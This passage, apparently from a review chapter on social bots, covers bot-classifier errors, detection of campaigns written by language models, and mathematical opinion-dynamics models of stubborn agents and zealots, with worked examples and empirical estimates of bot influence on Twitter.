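Wrong labels also distort estimates of influence. Suppose that, among the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example, a reply from a bot lowers a reader's support for the tram line by 0.10, while a reply from a person has no effect. Suppose too that every account sends the same number of replies and that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to how an account affects readers. Replies from accounts labelled as bots then lower support by 0.047 on average, because only 47% of those accounts are bots. Replies from the other 830 accounts lower it by 0.002 on average, because 20 of them are bots that the classifier missed. The researcher therefore finds a difference of 0.045, less than half the true difference of 0.10.

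Errors of this kind make the measured difference between bots and people smaller than the real one. They do not create a difference where none exists, because if bots and people had the same effect, the effects of the two labelled groups would differ only by chance.

Now suppose that none of the 1,000 accounts is a bot, but 100 belong to people who post all day and quarrel with everyone. A reply from one of these people lowers a reader's support by 0.10, and a reply from anyone else has no effect. If the classifier mistakes constant posting for automation and labels exactly these 100 accounts as bots, the researcher will wrongly conclude that bots lower support by 0.10.

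Classifiers sometimes mistake very active people for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of tweets about mask-wearing in which researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had labelled 29 of the accounts as bots, and many of those belonged to people who were just very active.

How researchers collect accounts partly determines which people a classifier mislabels as bots. Lists of followers include many dormant accounts, and mislabelling those makes bots look inactive. A collection of protest tweets includes only people who tweeted, so the people mislabelled are more likely to be very active. Li and colleagues found that climate activists' tweets became more negative after contact with accounts labelled as bots. If many of those accounts belonged to combative people, the finding would partly reflect contact with people rather than bots. Comparing the activists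 with similar users who had no such contact does not solve this, because the possible error is in the labels of the accounts the activists encountered.

A researcher can test for the problem by hand-checking random samples from both groups and seeing whether the mislabelled people differ from other people in ways that affect the outcome. *Social Bots* (2023) recommends labelling accounts from the discussion under study and training a new classifier on them, but says this is often not feasible.

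### Language models and the loss of data

Copied text used to be an easy sign of a campaign, but language models can now word the same message differently for every account. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) found that simple similarity measures no longer detected campaigns written this way.

Other kinds of coordination can remain visible. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 paper by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Yang and Menczer reported that classifiers designed to recognise machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, but that the accounts' pattern of replying to and reposting one another exposed them.

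A classifier that is unreliable on single posts can still reveal a campaign if many artificial posts appear at once. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of human posts and correctly flags 60% of artificial ones. If 600 posts appear in an hour and all are human, it flags about 120. If 100 of the 600 are artificial, it flags about 160, far more than would be likely by chance. The researcher cannot tell which of the 160 belong to the campaign, and a campaign of ten posts would go unnoticed.

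Grimme developed this approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026). He used GPT to generate messages and placed them in streams of real posts, so he knew which were artificial. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to sort texts, performed best of the classifiers he compared. He recovered clear patterns of small campaigns in the synthetic tests by combining its classifications across time, users and topics. In data from the 2024 American presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

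The synthetic tests are the stronger evidence, because no one had a list of the real campaigns in the election data. Ordinary users also write posts with language models, so many AI-written posts on one topic may come from many people using the same writing tool.

Researchers can get labels they trust by planting a campaign themselves, because they then know every member of it. *TeleTwin* (2026) adds artificial channels to real data from the messaging service Telegram, and also to a simulation in which other simulated channels can forward the campaign's posts. Each artificial channel imitates the style of a real one and publishes ten ordinary posts a day as cover, alongside posts that push a fictional story. However, the test covers only the kinds of campaign the researchers thought to build.

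Checking labels on real accounts has become harder. For the Extinction Rebellion study, Li and colleagues used an academic programme that gave researchers access to Twitter's full archive. Twitter, now X, ended that programme in 2023, and Botometer, which depended on Twitter's data, stopped scoring new accounts. Researchers can still get some newer data, as the work on the 2024 election shows, but many still use old collections. The 2026 evaluation by Di Marco and colleagues uses election tweets from 2019, and the 2026 Black Lives Matter study uses protest tweets from 2020, all posted before ChatGPT existed.

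## Agents that influence others and never change their own opinion

In a mathematical model, the modeller decides which agents are bots, so none are mislabelled. The oldest way to represent a bot is as a stubborn agent, which has a fixed opinion, as a bot does, but no hidden controller, false identity or plan.

### From mass media to zealots

Models of stubborn agents are older than social media. In 1968 Taylor published a model in which people influence one another and also listen to sources, such as mass media, whose opinions never change. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that each of these sources is formally the same as an extra stubborn agent. Starnini and colleagues mention work from the 1990s by the physicist Serge Galam, who wrote of "biased individuals".

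The word "zealot" became attached to the idea in 2003, when Mobilia, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, added one biased agent to the voter model. This zealot copies its neighbours as everyone else does, so it can temporarily abandon its favourite opinion, but it also returns to that opinion spontaneously at a fixed rate. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) is therefore not quite right to credit Mobilia with introducing agents whose opinions cannot change.

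Mobilia placed the zealot in an infinite grid of voters. On a line or a flat surface, every voter eventually sides with the zealot. This takes very long on a flat surface, because the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the time elapsed. The gap left after 10,000 units of time takes until about 100 million units to halve. In a three-dimensional grid, the zealot never wins everyone over, and its effect on a voter is inversely proportional to the distance between them.

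The difference arises because each opinion was copied through a chain of people. Ana copied hers from Ben, who copied his from Cleo, and so on. Traced backward, this chain is a random walk on the grid. On a line or a flat surface, the walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

Real groups are finite, and in a finite connected group everyone eventually adopts a lone zealot's opinion. On the grids Mobilia studied, the time this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of voters.

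*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) later simplified the zealot to an agent that never changes its opinion, which is now the usual meaning of the term.

### The long-run formula

In DeGroot averaging, a modeller can calculate exactly where stubborn agents lead everyone else. Divide the agents into humans, H, and stubborn agents, B. Let x_H(t) be the list of the humans' opinions at time *t*, and b the list of the stubborn agents' fixed opinions. The matrix A holds the weights that humans give to themselves and one another, and C holds the weights they give to the stubborn agents. Then

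x_H(t+1) = A x_H(t) + C b.

If the humans' opinions settle at some x*, another round of averaging leaves them where they are, so x* = A x* + C b. Solving for x* gives

x* = (I − A)⁻¹ C b,

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.

Whether opinions do settle there depends on what happens to the remaining gap. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, shows that after *t* rounds it is

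x_H(t) − x* = Aᵗ (x_H(0) − x*).

A human who listens to a stubborn agent gives other humans a total weight below 1, which shrinks the gap a little in every round. The gap eventually disappears for everybody if every human is influenced by some stubborn agent, directly or through other people. If some humans listen only to one another, I − A has no inverse and the formula fails. Those humans keep averaging their own opinions, unaffected by the bots.

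Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013) point out in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* that each human's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions, so the humans' initial opinions have no effect on it.

Suppose that Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to her own opinion of the tram line, 0.3 to Ben's and 0.2 to that of a bot fixed at 1. Ben gives 0.5 to his own, 0.4 to Ana's and 0.1 to that of Eva, a resident who will always be against the line and stays at 0. In the long run,

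Ana = 0.5 × Ana + 0.3 × Ben + 0.2

Ben = 0.5 × Ben + 0.4 × Ana.

The solution is 0.77 for Ana and 0.62 for Ben, even if both began as firm opponents. Ben has never read a post by the bot, but he ends up on the bot's side of the scale because he listens to Ana.

Without Eva, the bot would take both of them all the way to 1. The same happens in a group of any size if the bot is the only stubborn agent. Suppose every human starts at 0 and gives the bot a weight of only 0.05, leaving 0.95 for humans. They all hold the same opinion at any given time, so

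x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + 0.05, which gives x(t) = 1 − 0.95ᵗ.

The humans' opinions are at 0.05 after one round, about 0.51 after 14 rounds, and 0.90 after 45 rounds, and they converge to 1. A smaller weight only slows this down. With a weight of 0.001, the humans need 693 rounds to pass 0.5, but their opinions still converge to 1.

### People who hold on to their starting view

The result changes if people never quite let go of what they thought at the beginning. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen built this into DeGroot averaging in 1990. Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Opinion Maximization*, describe the Friedkin-Johnsen model as the most common one in research on how to shift a group's average opinion. In its usual form each person keeps a fixed weight on their starting opinion, and the rest goes to current opinions as before. If the matrix D holds the weights on starting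 opinions, the long-run result becomes

x* = (I − A)⁻¹ (C b + D x_H(0)).

In the example, let each human keep a weight of 0.20 on their starting view, which was 0. The bot still gets 0.05, and 0.75 remains for the humans' current opinions. The humans settle where

x = 0.75x + 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 0,

which is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. The bot has the same weight as before and just as much time, but now it moves people only a fifth of the way.

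When everybody starts at 0, the limit is the bot's weight divided by the sum of the bot's weight and the weight on the starting view. Even a faint attachment to the starting view therefore matters in the end:

| Weight on own starting view | Opinion after 14 rounds | Opinion in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two rows are almost the same after 14 rounds, so a researcher who followed these people only that long could hardly tell the groups apart. But one group is moving toward full agreement with the bot, while the other will stop short of it.

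People who hold on to their starting view also protect those who don't from the bot's influence. Suppose that all humans start at 0 and the bot stays at 1. Half the humans give a weight of 0.20 to their starting view, and the other half give it none. Everyone gives 0.05 to the bot and the rest to the average human opinion. The first half end at 0.30. The second half end at 0.37, but would have ended at 1 if nobody had given any weight to their starting view.

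The two models also give different results when a platform removes the bot after round 14. Under plain DeGroot averaging, the humans stay at 0.51 because they all agree by then and nothing pulls them back toward their starting views. In the model where they keep a weight of 0.20 on their starting views, if they shift the 0.05 weight they gave the bot to one another, their opinion falls from 0.20 to below 0.01 in another 14 rounds.

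*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* reports that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups, which it calls unusual for a model of opinion. The experiments give some reason to expect people to hold on to their starting views to some extent, but they don't supply the weights for millions of social media users who come across a bot. As the table shows, a difference of a few hundredths in one weight can decide whether the bot wins. Theologis and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the model's parameters are fully known, as most work on shifting opinion does. They treat people's inner opinions as uncertain and plan for the worst case.

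Holding on to a starting view is mathematically the same as listening to a private stubborn agent who always repeats that view. In that sense, the bot in the second example has one stubborn opponent for each human.

### Stubborn agents with a yes-or-no opinion

In the voter model, it is easy to calculate how much stubborn opponents limit a bot's influence. In a complete network, where everyone sees everyone else, suppose z₁ stubborn agents hold opinion 1 (in favour of the tram line) and z₀ hold opinion 0 (against it). Among the persuadable users, h₁ are currently in favour and h₀ against.

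At each step chance picks one agent, who copies another at random unless the agent picked is stubborn. The number of supporters rises by one if an opponent copies a supporter, and the probability of this is proportional to h₀(h₁ + z₁). It falls by one with a probability proportional to h₁(h₀ + z₀). The difference between the two is

h₀z₁ − h₁z₀.

The term h₀h₁ has dropped out, because persuadable users convert one another equally often in both directions. Only the stubborn agents push the average anywhere, and they stop doing so when h₁/h₀ = z₁/z₀. On average, then, the share of people in favour tends to

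z₁ / (z₀ + z₁).

Mobilia and colleagues obtained this result for very large complete networks. It does not depend on the number of persuadable users or their initial opinions. Given enough time, five bots therefore win over a whole town or country if they have no stubborn opponents, and half of it if they have five.

Ordinary users can also hold opinions that never change, and the more such users there are, the less effect a few bots have. The following table shows the average long-run share of people in favour, with and without five bots that are also in favour.

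| Native stubborn supporters | Native stubborn opponents | Share in favour without bots | Share in favour with five bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All or none, by chance | 100% |
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 25 | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 250 | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In the last two rows, the native users are divided in the same proportion, but the bots gain 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.6 when there are ten times as many partisans. A campaign has much less effect when it enters a dispute where many people have already made up their minds than when it raises a subject on which nobody has a firm view.

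The number of stubborn agents also determines how quickly opinion approaches the long-run average. In a group of 1,000 where five bots are the only stubborn agents, the gap between current opinion and that average halves in about 140 rounds, where a round is the time in which each agent gets one turn on average. Adding 45 stubborn opponents shortens this to about 14 rounds, but then only a tenth of the group ends up holding the bots' opinion.

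The formula gives an average over time, and actual opinion keeps fluctuating around it. With one zealot on each side, every possible split is equally likely at any moment. With 50 on each side, the share in favour typically strays about 5 percentage points from half, whether the group has 10,000 members or 10 million. Mobilia and colleagues compared such fluctuations with American presidential elections since 1876, in which the winner's share ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. The resemblance is only qualitative, because they could choose the number of zealots that produced it. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) combined stubborn agents with continuous opinions and also found lasting disagreement and fluctuation.

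Few real networks are complete, but Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou (2022), in *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots*, proved that the same average holds in any connected network if the stubborn agents are placed at random. Their proof uses a result from *Binary opinion dynamics with stubborn agents* (Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2013). In that result, a random walk starts at a user and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it meets a stubborn agent. The long-run probability that the user holds opinion 1 equals the probability that this agent holds it. When the stubborn agents are placed at random, the walk is equally likely to meet any of them first, so the probability is z₁/(z₀ + z₁).

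Vendeville and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 users, 20 of them zealots for opinion 0 and 40 for opinion 1. The formula predicts that an average of 66.7 users will hold opinion 1. They ran 500 simulations on each of ten networks. The average error was 0.8% in the complete network and 4.7% in the worst case, a sparse network where a few users have most of the connections. A controller doesn't place accounts at random, and can do better than this average by choosing whom to target.

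Vendeville and colleagues propose using zealots for a benevolent purpose, to restore some diversity of opinion. In a group whose only zealots hold opinion 0, everyone ends up with that opinion, so they suggest adding zealots for opinion 1 or converting existing members. If the group has 20 zealots for opinion 0, it needs 20 for opinion 1 to reach an even split.

They also consider a backfire effect, in which each new zealot provokes some ordinary users into becoming zealots for the opposite side. If every two new zealots create one opposing zealot, reaching an even split takes 40 new zealots instead of 20, and no number of them can bring the average above two thirds. They assumed the strength of this reaction and did not measure it. If the new zealots are accounts that pose as ordinary members, the proposal is itself an influence campaign, and the model's results are the same whether its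 purpose is diversity or propaganda.

### When a small fixed minority wins

These theorems show that a tiny minority of bots will eventually win everyone over if the bots all hold the same position, can reach everyone and have unlimited time, and if no one else has a fixed opinion or keeps even a little weight on their starting view. The theorems are sound, so any disagreement has to be about whether these assumptions fit real networks.

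Almost every political dispute probably includes some participants who never change their opinion, such as parties, newspapers and committed citizens, and these were there before the bots. In the DeGroot and voter models, a single such opponent can prevent the bots from winning completely, even if outnumbered, as long as its influence can reach the other agents. How far the bots shift opinion then depends on how many unchanging agents each side has and how much weight others give them, which researchers would have to measure.

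Unlimited time is also unrealistic, because elections have dates and platforms remove accounts. Rounds in the models also have no defined length in real time. If people revise their opinion of the tram line once a day, 14 rounds take two weeks. If they revise it once a year, 14 rounds take 14 years, and the council will have built the line long before then. Boudourides warns against using the speed at which the model settles to estimate how fast influence works in the real world without suitable data.

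Time matters even more if people become less open to influence. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* argues that models should let agents become more stubborn over time. Suppose that the humans in the first example give the bot a weight of 0.05 in the first round and half as much in each round after that, because they get used to its posts. Their opinion never passes 0.10, even though none of them holds on to a starting view and the bot never stops posting.

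The results also depend on how people respond to one another. Under bounded confidence, Ana would ignore a bot whose position was too far from her own. In the voter model, her chance of switching sides is proportional to the share of her neighbours on the other side. Starnini and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Kitching and colleagues that if this chance instead rises less than proportionally, no number of zealots on one side can bring about complete agreement.

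A stubborn agent in these models need not be a bot. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) models an outside controller with a fixed opinion and one-way links, which may be a political party, a media company or an advertiser. If Eva and the bot in the first example swapped opinions and links, so that Eva held 1 and the bot held 0, Ana and Ben would still end at 0.77 and 0.62. Replacing an inauthentic account with an equally stubborn ordinary user can't change the outcome in these models, so they provide no evidence on whether it would in reality.

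Opinion data alone may not reveal whether a group contains stubborn agents, or zealots. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) shows that voters exposed to zealots behave exactly like voters who have no zealots among them but sometimes choose an opinion independently of their neighbours. For example, in a group of 1,000 with five zealots on each side, a persuadable user copies a zealot about 1% of the time and is then equally likely to get either opinion. A user who instead chose an opinion by coin toss 1% of the time would behave the same way.

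In a model, bots differ from stubborn people only if the modeller gives bots some further property. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* does this by treating bots as a separate category with their own strength.

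## Models that treat bots as a separate population

A modeller can distinguish bots from stubborn people by giving bots their own parameters. Bots may make up a fixed share of the population, regardless of how many people change their minds. A bot may have a different influence weight from a human, so that its posts shift a reader's opinion more or less than a friend's would, and it may post more often. Bots influence people without being influenced by them.

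The voter model needs only a small change. Suppose a persuadable user is *q* times as likely to copy a given bot as to copy a given person. If z₁ bots favour the tram line and z₀ stubborn residents oppose it, the average share of persuadable users in favour tends to

q z₁ / (q z₁ + z₀).

With five bots and 45 stubborn opponents, this share is 10% if *q* = 1, 25% if *q* = 3, and about 2% if *q* = 0.2. If people copy a random post rather than a random account, *q* is the number of posts a bot writes for each one a person writes. Five bots that post three times as often as people then have the same influence as 15 bots that post as often as people.

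### Bots that spread intolerance

In *Bi-layer voter model*, Vega-Oliveros, Grande and colleagues (2022) let bots pass on tolerance or intolerance as well as opinions. Each person in their model holds opinion A or B and is either tolerant or intolerant. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies the tolerance or intolerance of a random neighbour in one network and considers the opinion of a random neighbour in another. The two networks contain the same people but can have different links, so someone might learn tolerance from colleagues and get political opinions from family. A tolerant person always adopts the neighbour's opinion. An intolerant person adopts a different opinion only with probability γ, and becomes tolerant when they do.

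The bots always hold opinion B and are always intolerant. People see a bot as one more intolerant person with opinion B, and may copy its opinion, its intolerance or both.

Without bots, intolerance dies out, because people who change their minds become tolerant. The model then behaves like an ordinary voter model, in which chance decides which opinion wins. With any constant share of bots and γ above zero, everyone ends up intolerant and in favour of B. If γ is zero, intolerant supporters of A never change their minds, so B never wins everyone over. Simulations with 10,000 people on two kinds of network gave the same outcomes.

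The time this takes depends strongly on γ. In a population of 10,000 with 10% bots, the formulas of Vega-Oliveros and colleagues give roughly 90 rounds if γ = 1, when intolerant people change their minds as readily as tolerant ones, and about 15,000 rounds if γ = 0.001.

Opinion B wins, as expected, because the bots are the only agents that never change. The new result is that the bots make the population intolerant when it would otherwise have ended up tolerant. This result depends on the assumption that people pick up intolerance from a bot as easily as from a friend, which the simulations do not test.

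### Limited memory and delayed posts

People on social media see only some of what others post, and often see it late. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, from August 2026, includes both limits. In each round everyone says yes or no. Ana remembers *M* of Ben's earlier posts, which need not be his latest, and forms an impression of him:

impression of Ben = c₁ + c₂ × (number of yes posts she remembers).

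The probability that Ana says yes in the next round is a weighted average of the strengths of the bots she sees and her impressions of the people she listens to, including herself. A bot's strength, η, is the fixed probability that it says yes in any round.

In one simulation, c₁ = 0.05, c₂ = 0.1 and M = 5. Ana's impression of Ben is then 0.05 if she remembers only noes and 0.55 if she remembers five yeses. Without bots, everyone ends up saying yes c₁ / (1 − c₂M) = 10% of the time, whatever the network looks like. A bot that has a weight of 0.2 with everyone and says yes 80% of the time raises that rate to 33%. One that says yes 5% of the time lowers it to 8%.

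The first bot does not bring people all the way to 80% because their impressions never fully follow what they have seen. Rearranging the equations shows that each person in effect gives a weight of 0.2 to the bot, 0.4 to other people's current behaviour and 0.4 to the original 10%. The long-run probability *P* therefore satisfies

P = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × P + 0.4 × 0.1,

which gives P = 0.33. The fixed 10% does the same job here as a starting view does in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Delays affect how opinions get there but not where they end up, provided that people remember the same number of posts.

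The paper's main theorem is that a single bot makes everyone more likely to say yes if and only if its strength exceeds the level people would reach without it. The paper calls this a sharp threshold that holds for any network. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because adding a number above the average always raises the average. The theorem also requires c₁ and c₂ to be the same for everyone.

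A second theorem describes when bots cancel one another out. For each person, the sum over all bots of

weight × (strength − level without bots)

has to be zero. With a bot-free level of 10%, suppose that a campaign bot says yes 80% of the time and has a weight of 0.01. A counter-bot that says yes 3% of the time then needs a weight of 0.10, ten times as much, because it is so much closer to what people think already. The sum has to be zero for every person separately, so the counter-bot must reach the same people in the same proportions. The paper suggests designing counter-bots in this way, but whoever did so would need to know who sees the campaign and how much weight they give it.

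*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* describes its bots as "categorically distinct from ordinary agents", but its equations define a bot only by a strength and a set of weights, which a stubborn person could also have.

### When there is a true answer

*Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization* (Azzimonti and Fernandes, 2018) models people trying to learn a fact, such as how well masks prevent infection. The true answer is a number θ between 0 and 1, whereas in the models described so far no opinion is right or wrong. Each person keeps two running totals, α for evidence pointing to 1 and β for evidence pointing to 0, and holds the opinion α / (α + β).

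In every round each person receives one piece of unbiased news, *s*, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. They add it to their totals and combine the result with the totals of the accounts they heard from:

new α = (1 − ω)(α + s) + ω × (average α of those accounts)

new β = (1 − ω)(β + 1 − s) + ω × (average β of those accounts).

The number ω is the weight people give to social media. If they hear from nobody in a round, they rely on the news alone.

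The model has two bots, one on each side, and both ignore the news and everyone else. In each round, one adds κ to its α and the other adds κ to its β, with κ set to 25 in the main simulations. Their opinions therefore start out moderate and move towards 1 and 0 respectively, which is meant to represent bots that disguise themselves as ordinary users.

Because people share their totals and not just their opinions, they treat volume as evidence. Suppose that Ana's totals are 10 and 10, her news in this round points to 0, and the only account she hears from is a bot with totals of 100 and 1. If ω = 0.5, her new totals are 55 and 6, and her opinion jumps from 0.50 to 0.90. Averaging her opinion after the news with the bot's would have raised it only to 0.73, but combining totals makes her treat the bot as much better informed than she is.

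In the simulations, only 15% of people follow a bot. The others recognise bots and ignore them, but cannot tell where their friends' views came from. Azzimonti and Fernandes built a network of 3,991 people that resembled part of Twitter, set θ at 0.5, and placed the bots' followers at random in 1,233 different ways. The long-run average opinion ranged from 0.03 to 0.97, and in half the cases it was below 0.26 or above 0.75. When one bot had many more followers than the other, almost everyone tended to move towards its view, so people agreed with one another but were wrong. When the bots were evenly matched, people disagreed more but were closer to the truth on average.

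That last result depends partly on the value chosen for θ. When θ is 0.5, the truth lies exactly halfway between the bots, so two equally strong bots pull the average towards the correct answer. Using ten bots instead of two, or doubling the share of followers, even reduced misinformation. This benefit disappeared when θ was 0.8.

The 15% figure comes from a survey in which that share of people said they were only a little confident they could recognise fake news. It does not measure how many people follow bots. Azzimonti and Fernandes also had no data for setting ω, and they call their choice somewhat arbitrary. The simulations therefore show that bots with few direct followers could mislead a whole network, but not how much bots have misled people on Twitter.

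In *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, Vial and Subramanian (2022) pointed out that these simulations ran for a fixed, large number of rounds. They used nearly the same rule for people and asked how the outcome depends on time. Their bots all keep adding evidence that the answer is 0, at the same rate that genuine news reaches people.

Let *T* be the number of rounds and *b*, roughly, the share of bots among the accounts that people follow. The theorem concerns large random networks in which *T* grows with the population. If T × b shrinks towards zero, a randomly chosen person learns the true answer. If T × b grows without limit, that person ends up believing the answer is 0. Even a very small share of bots is therefore enough to mislead people if the discussion lasts long enough.

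A simplified version shows how this happens. If everyone follows the same share of bots and ω = 0.5, the average estimate after *T* rounds is approximately

θ × (1 − e⁻ˣ) / x, where x = 0.5 × b × T.

For a true answer of 0.8 and one bot in every 1,000 followed accounts, this gives:

| Rounds | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

Genuine news keeps arriving, but in every round people replace a small part of their accumulated evidence with the bots' evidence, so little of any piece of news remains after thousands of rounds.

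Vial and Subramanian describe people who first learn the truth and then suddenly "forget" it. In their theorem, this happens between b⁻⁰·⁹⁹ and b⁻¹·⁰¹ rounds, where b is the share of followed accounts that are bots. With one bot per 1,000 followed accounts, that is between 933 and 1,072 rounds. Over that period, the estimate in the simplified version of the model falls only from 0.64 to 0.62. The forgetting is sudden only in the limit, as populations get larger and bots get rarer. The theorem also assumes that nobody recognizes the bots and that all bots argue for the same side.

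### Many weak bots and one strong source

A modeller can choose the number of bots, their weight and their activity separately, but a researcher who observes only people's opinions may be unable to recover these choices. Suppose that opinions follow linear averaging and Ana sees 20 bots, all fixed at 1, each with a weight of 0.002. Together they contribute

20 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.04

to her next opinion. A single source fixed at 1 with a weight of 0.04 contributes exactly the same. If everyone else who sees the bots gives them the same weights, all opinions are identical in every round. The long-run formula for stubborn agents therefore depends only on the bots' combined contribution to each person's opinion. The same is true of the model with memory and delays.

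Activity disappears into the total as well. If an account's weight is proportional to how often it posts, all of these sources have the same effect:

| Source, fixed at 1 | Posts per day by each account | Weight per daily post | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bots | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 4 bots | 5 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1 bot | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1 trusted newspaper | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A researcher with a perfect record of everyone's opinions could estimate the total weight of 0.04 but could not tell which row produced it. The difference matters when a platform decides how to respond. Suppose people start with an opinion of 0, give that opinion a weight of 0.20, give the sources a total weight of 0.04 and give the rest to one another. Their opinions settle at 0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17. If the source is 20 bots and the platform removes ten, opinion falls to 0.02 / 0.22 = 0.09, provided people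 give the freed weight to one another. If the source is a newspaper, the platform has no bots to remove.

Other data can help tell the rows apart. Post counts measure activity, and if the bots have different followers, a researcher with data on who follows whom can compare those followers' opinions.

A group of bots is not equivalent to a single heavily weighted source if people respond to the number of accounts. For example, Ana may speak up for the tram line only after three accounts she follows have done so. Three or more bots that she follows can then get her to speak up, but a single source cannot, however much weight she gives it.

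Treating several bots as one source can also fail under bounded confidence. In linear averaging, two equally weighted bots at 0.5 and 1 have the same effect as one source at 0.75 with their combined weight. But if Ana is at 0.4 and considers only opinions within 0.2 of her own, the bot at 0.5 influences her, while a source at 0.75 would not. Bots that share a position and have fixed weights still act as one source, because she considers either all of them or none.

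In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, the number of bots and their activity (κ) also have different effects. Ten bots with κ = 5 and two bots with κ = 25 both supply 25 units of false evidence per side in each round, but polarisation was about 20% higher with ten bots. Extra bots take up more of their followers' attention, while a higher κ makes each bot's opinion extreme sooner.

Azzimonti and Fernandes also ran a version of their model in which people listened only to accounts whose opinions were within 0.30, 0.15 or 0.10 of their own. Narrower limits led to lower typical levels of misinformation and polarisation. People who found nobody close enough relied on the unbiased news, which drew them towards the truth and, in time, towards one another. This result requires everyone to have access to unbiased news. Azzimonti and Fernandes add that it depends on where opinions start, and that bots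 might be more effective among people who begin with extreme opinions.

### Estimating the effect of bots in real networks

The models above use invented populations or, at most, a network shaped like a real one. Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, built a model from the accounts, follower links and tweets in Twitter discussions of the 2016 American presidential debates, Brexit in late 2018 and early 2019, and the French Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vest) protests in early 2019.

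Their model comes from *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, in which people move towards each post they see and become harder to move over time. In the long run, the opinion of every persuadable person is the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often those accounts post:

θᵢ = (sum of λⱼθⱼ) / (sum of λⱼ).

Here θⱼ is the opinion of account *j* and λⱼ its posting rate. If Ana follows Ben, who has opinion 0.3 and posts twice a day, and a bot that has opinion 1 and posts eight times a day, her opinion ends up at (2 × 0.3 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 0.86. If both posted equally often, it would end up at 0.65.

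The team estimated the effect of bots in five steps:

1. Train a neural network to score each tweet from 0 to 1, where 1 means support for Trump, Brexit or the Gilets Jaunes. The training tweets came from users whose profiles contained partisan phrases, such as "voteleave". On tweets held back from training, the network was right 83% to 92% of the time.
2. Take the average score of a user's tweets as that user's opinion, and treat everyone at or below 0.1 or at or above 0.9 as stubborn.
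3. Search the network of reposts for bots, which the method recognises as accounts that repost others a great deal and that others rarely repost. Add these accounts to the stubborn users.
4. Calculate the long-run opinions of everybody else from the stubborn users' opinions, the follower links and the posting rates.
5. Delete the bots and calculate again. The difference between the two averages is the estimated effect of the bots.

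| Discussion | Accounts | Labelled as bots | Average opinion without bots | Average opinion with bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. presidential debate | 77,563 | 396 (0.5%) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Brexit | 104,755 | 5,854 (5.6%) | Almost the same as with bots | Almost the same as without |
| Gilets Jaunes | 40,456 | 4,874 (12.0%) | 0.17 | 0.41 |

To validate the model, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues compared the opinions it calculated for persuadable users with the opinions in those users' tweets. The correlation was 0.43 for the debate and 0.78 for each of the other discussions. The average calculated opinion was close to the average in the tweets for the debate (0.42 against 0.40), but too low for Brexit (0.25 against 0.34) and the Gilets Jaunes (0.41 against 0.52).

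The number of bots did not reliably predict their estimated effect. Bots made up more than ten times as large a share of the Brexit discussion as of the debate, but hardly moved the average. In the debate, 260 bots favoured Trump and 136 opposed him, yet together they moved the average away from him. The team attributes this to the anti-Trump bots being more active, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318 for the pro-Trump bots.

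They tested this by giving every account the same posting rate. The bots then moved the average slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25. But equalizing the posting rates had itself lowered the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23. That drop of 0.35 is more than twice the shift of 0.15 that they had attributed to the bots. So the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that an account with twice as many posts has twice the influence. That assumption could be wrong, because readers may well skim past somebody who posts all day.

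The estimated effect also depends on how stubborn users are defined. When Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues widened the stubborn ranges for the debate from 0.075 at each end of the scale to 0.15, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.05. For the Gilets Jaunes, it fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when the ranges widened from 0.10 to 0.20. Wider ranges add thousands of stubborn native users, who limit the bots' effect. The team considers the widest ranges unrealistic because many of the users inside them may not be stubborn, though no one observed which users were.

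### Why removing bots from a model is not a causal test

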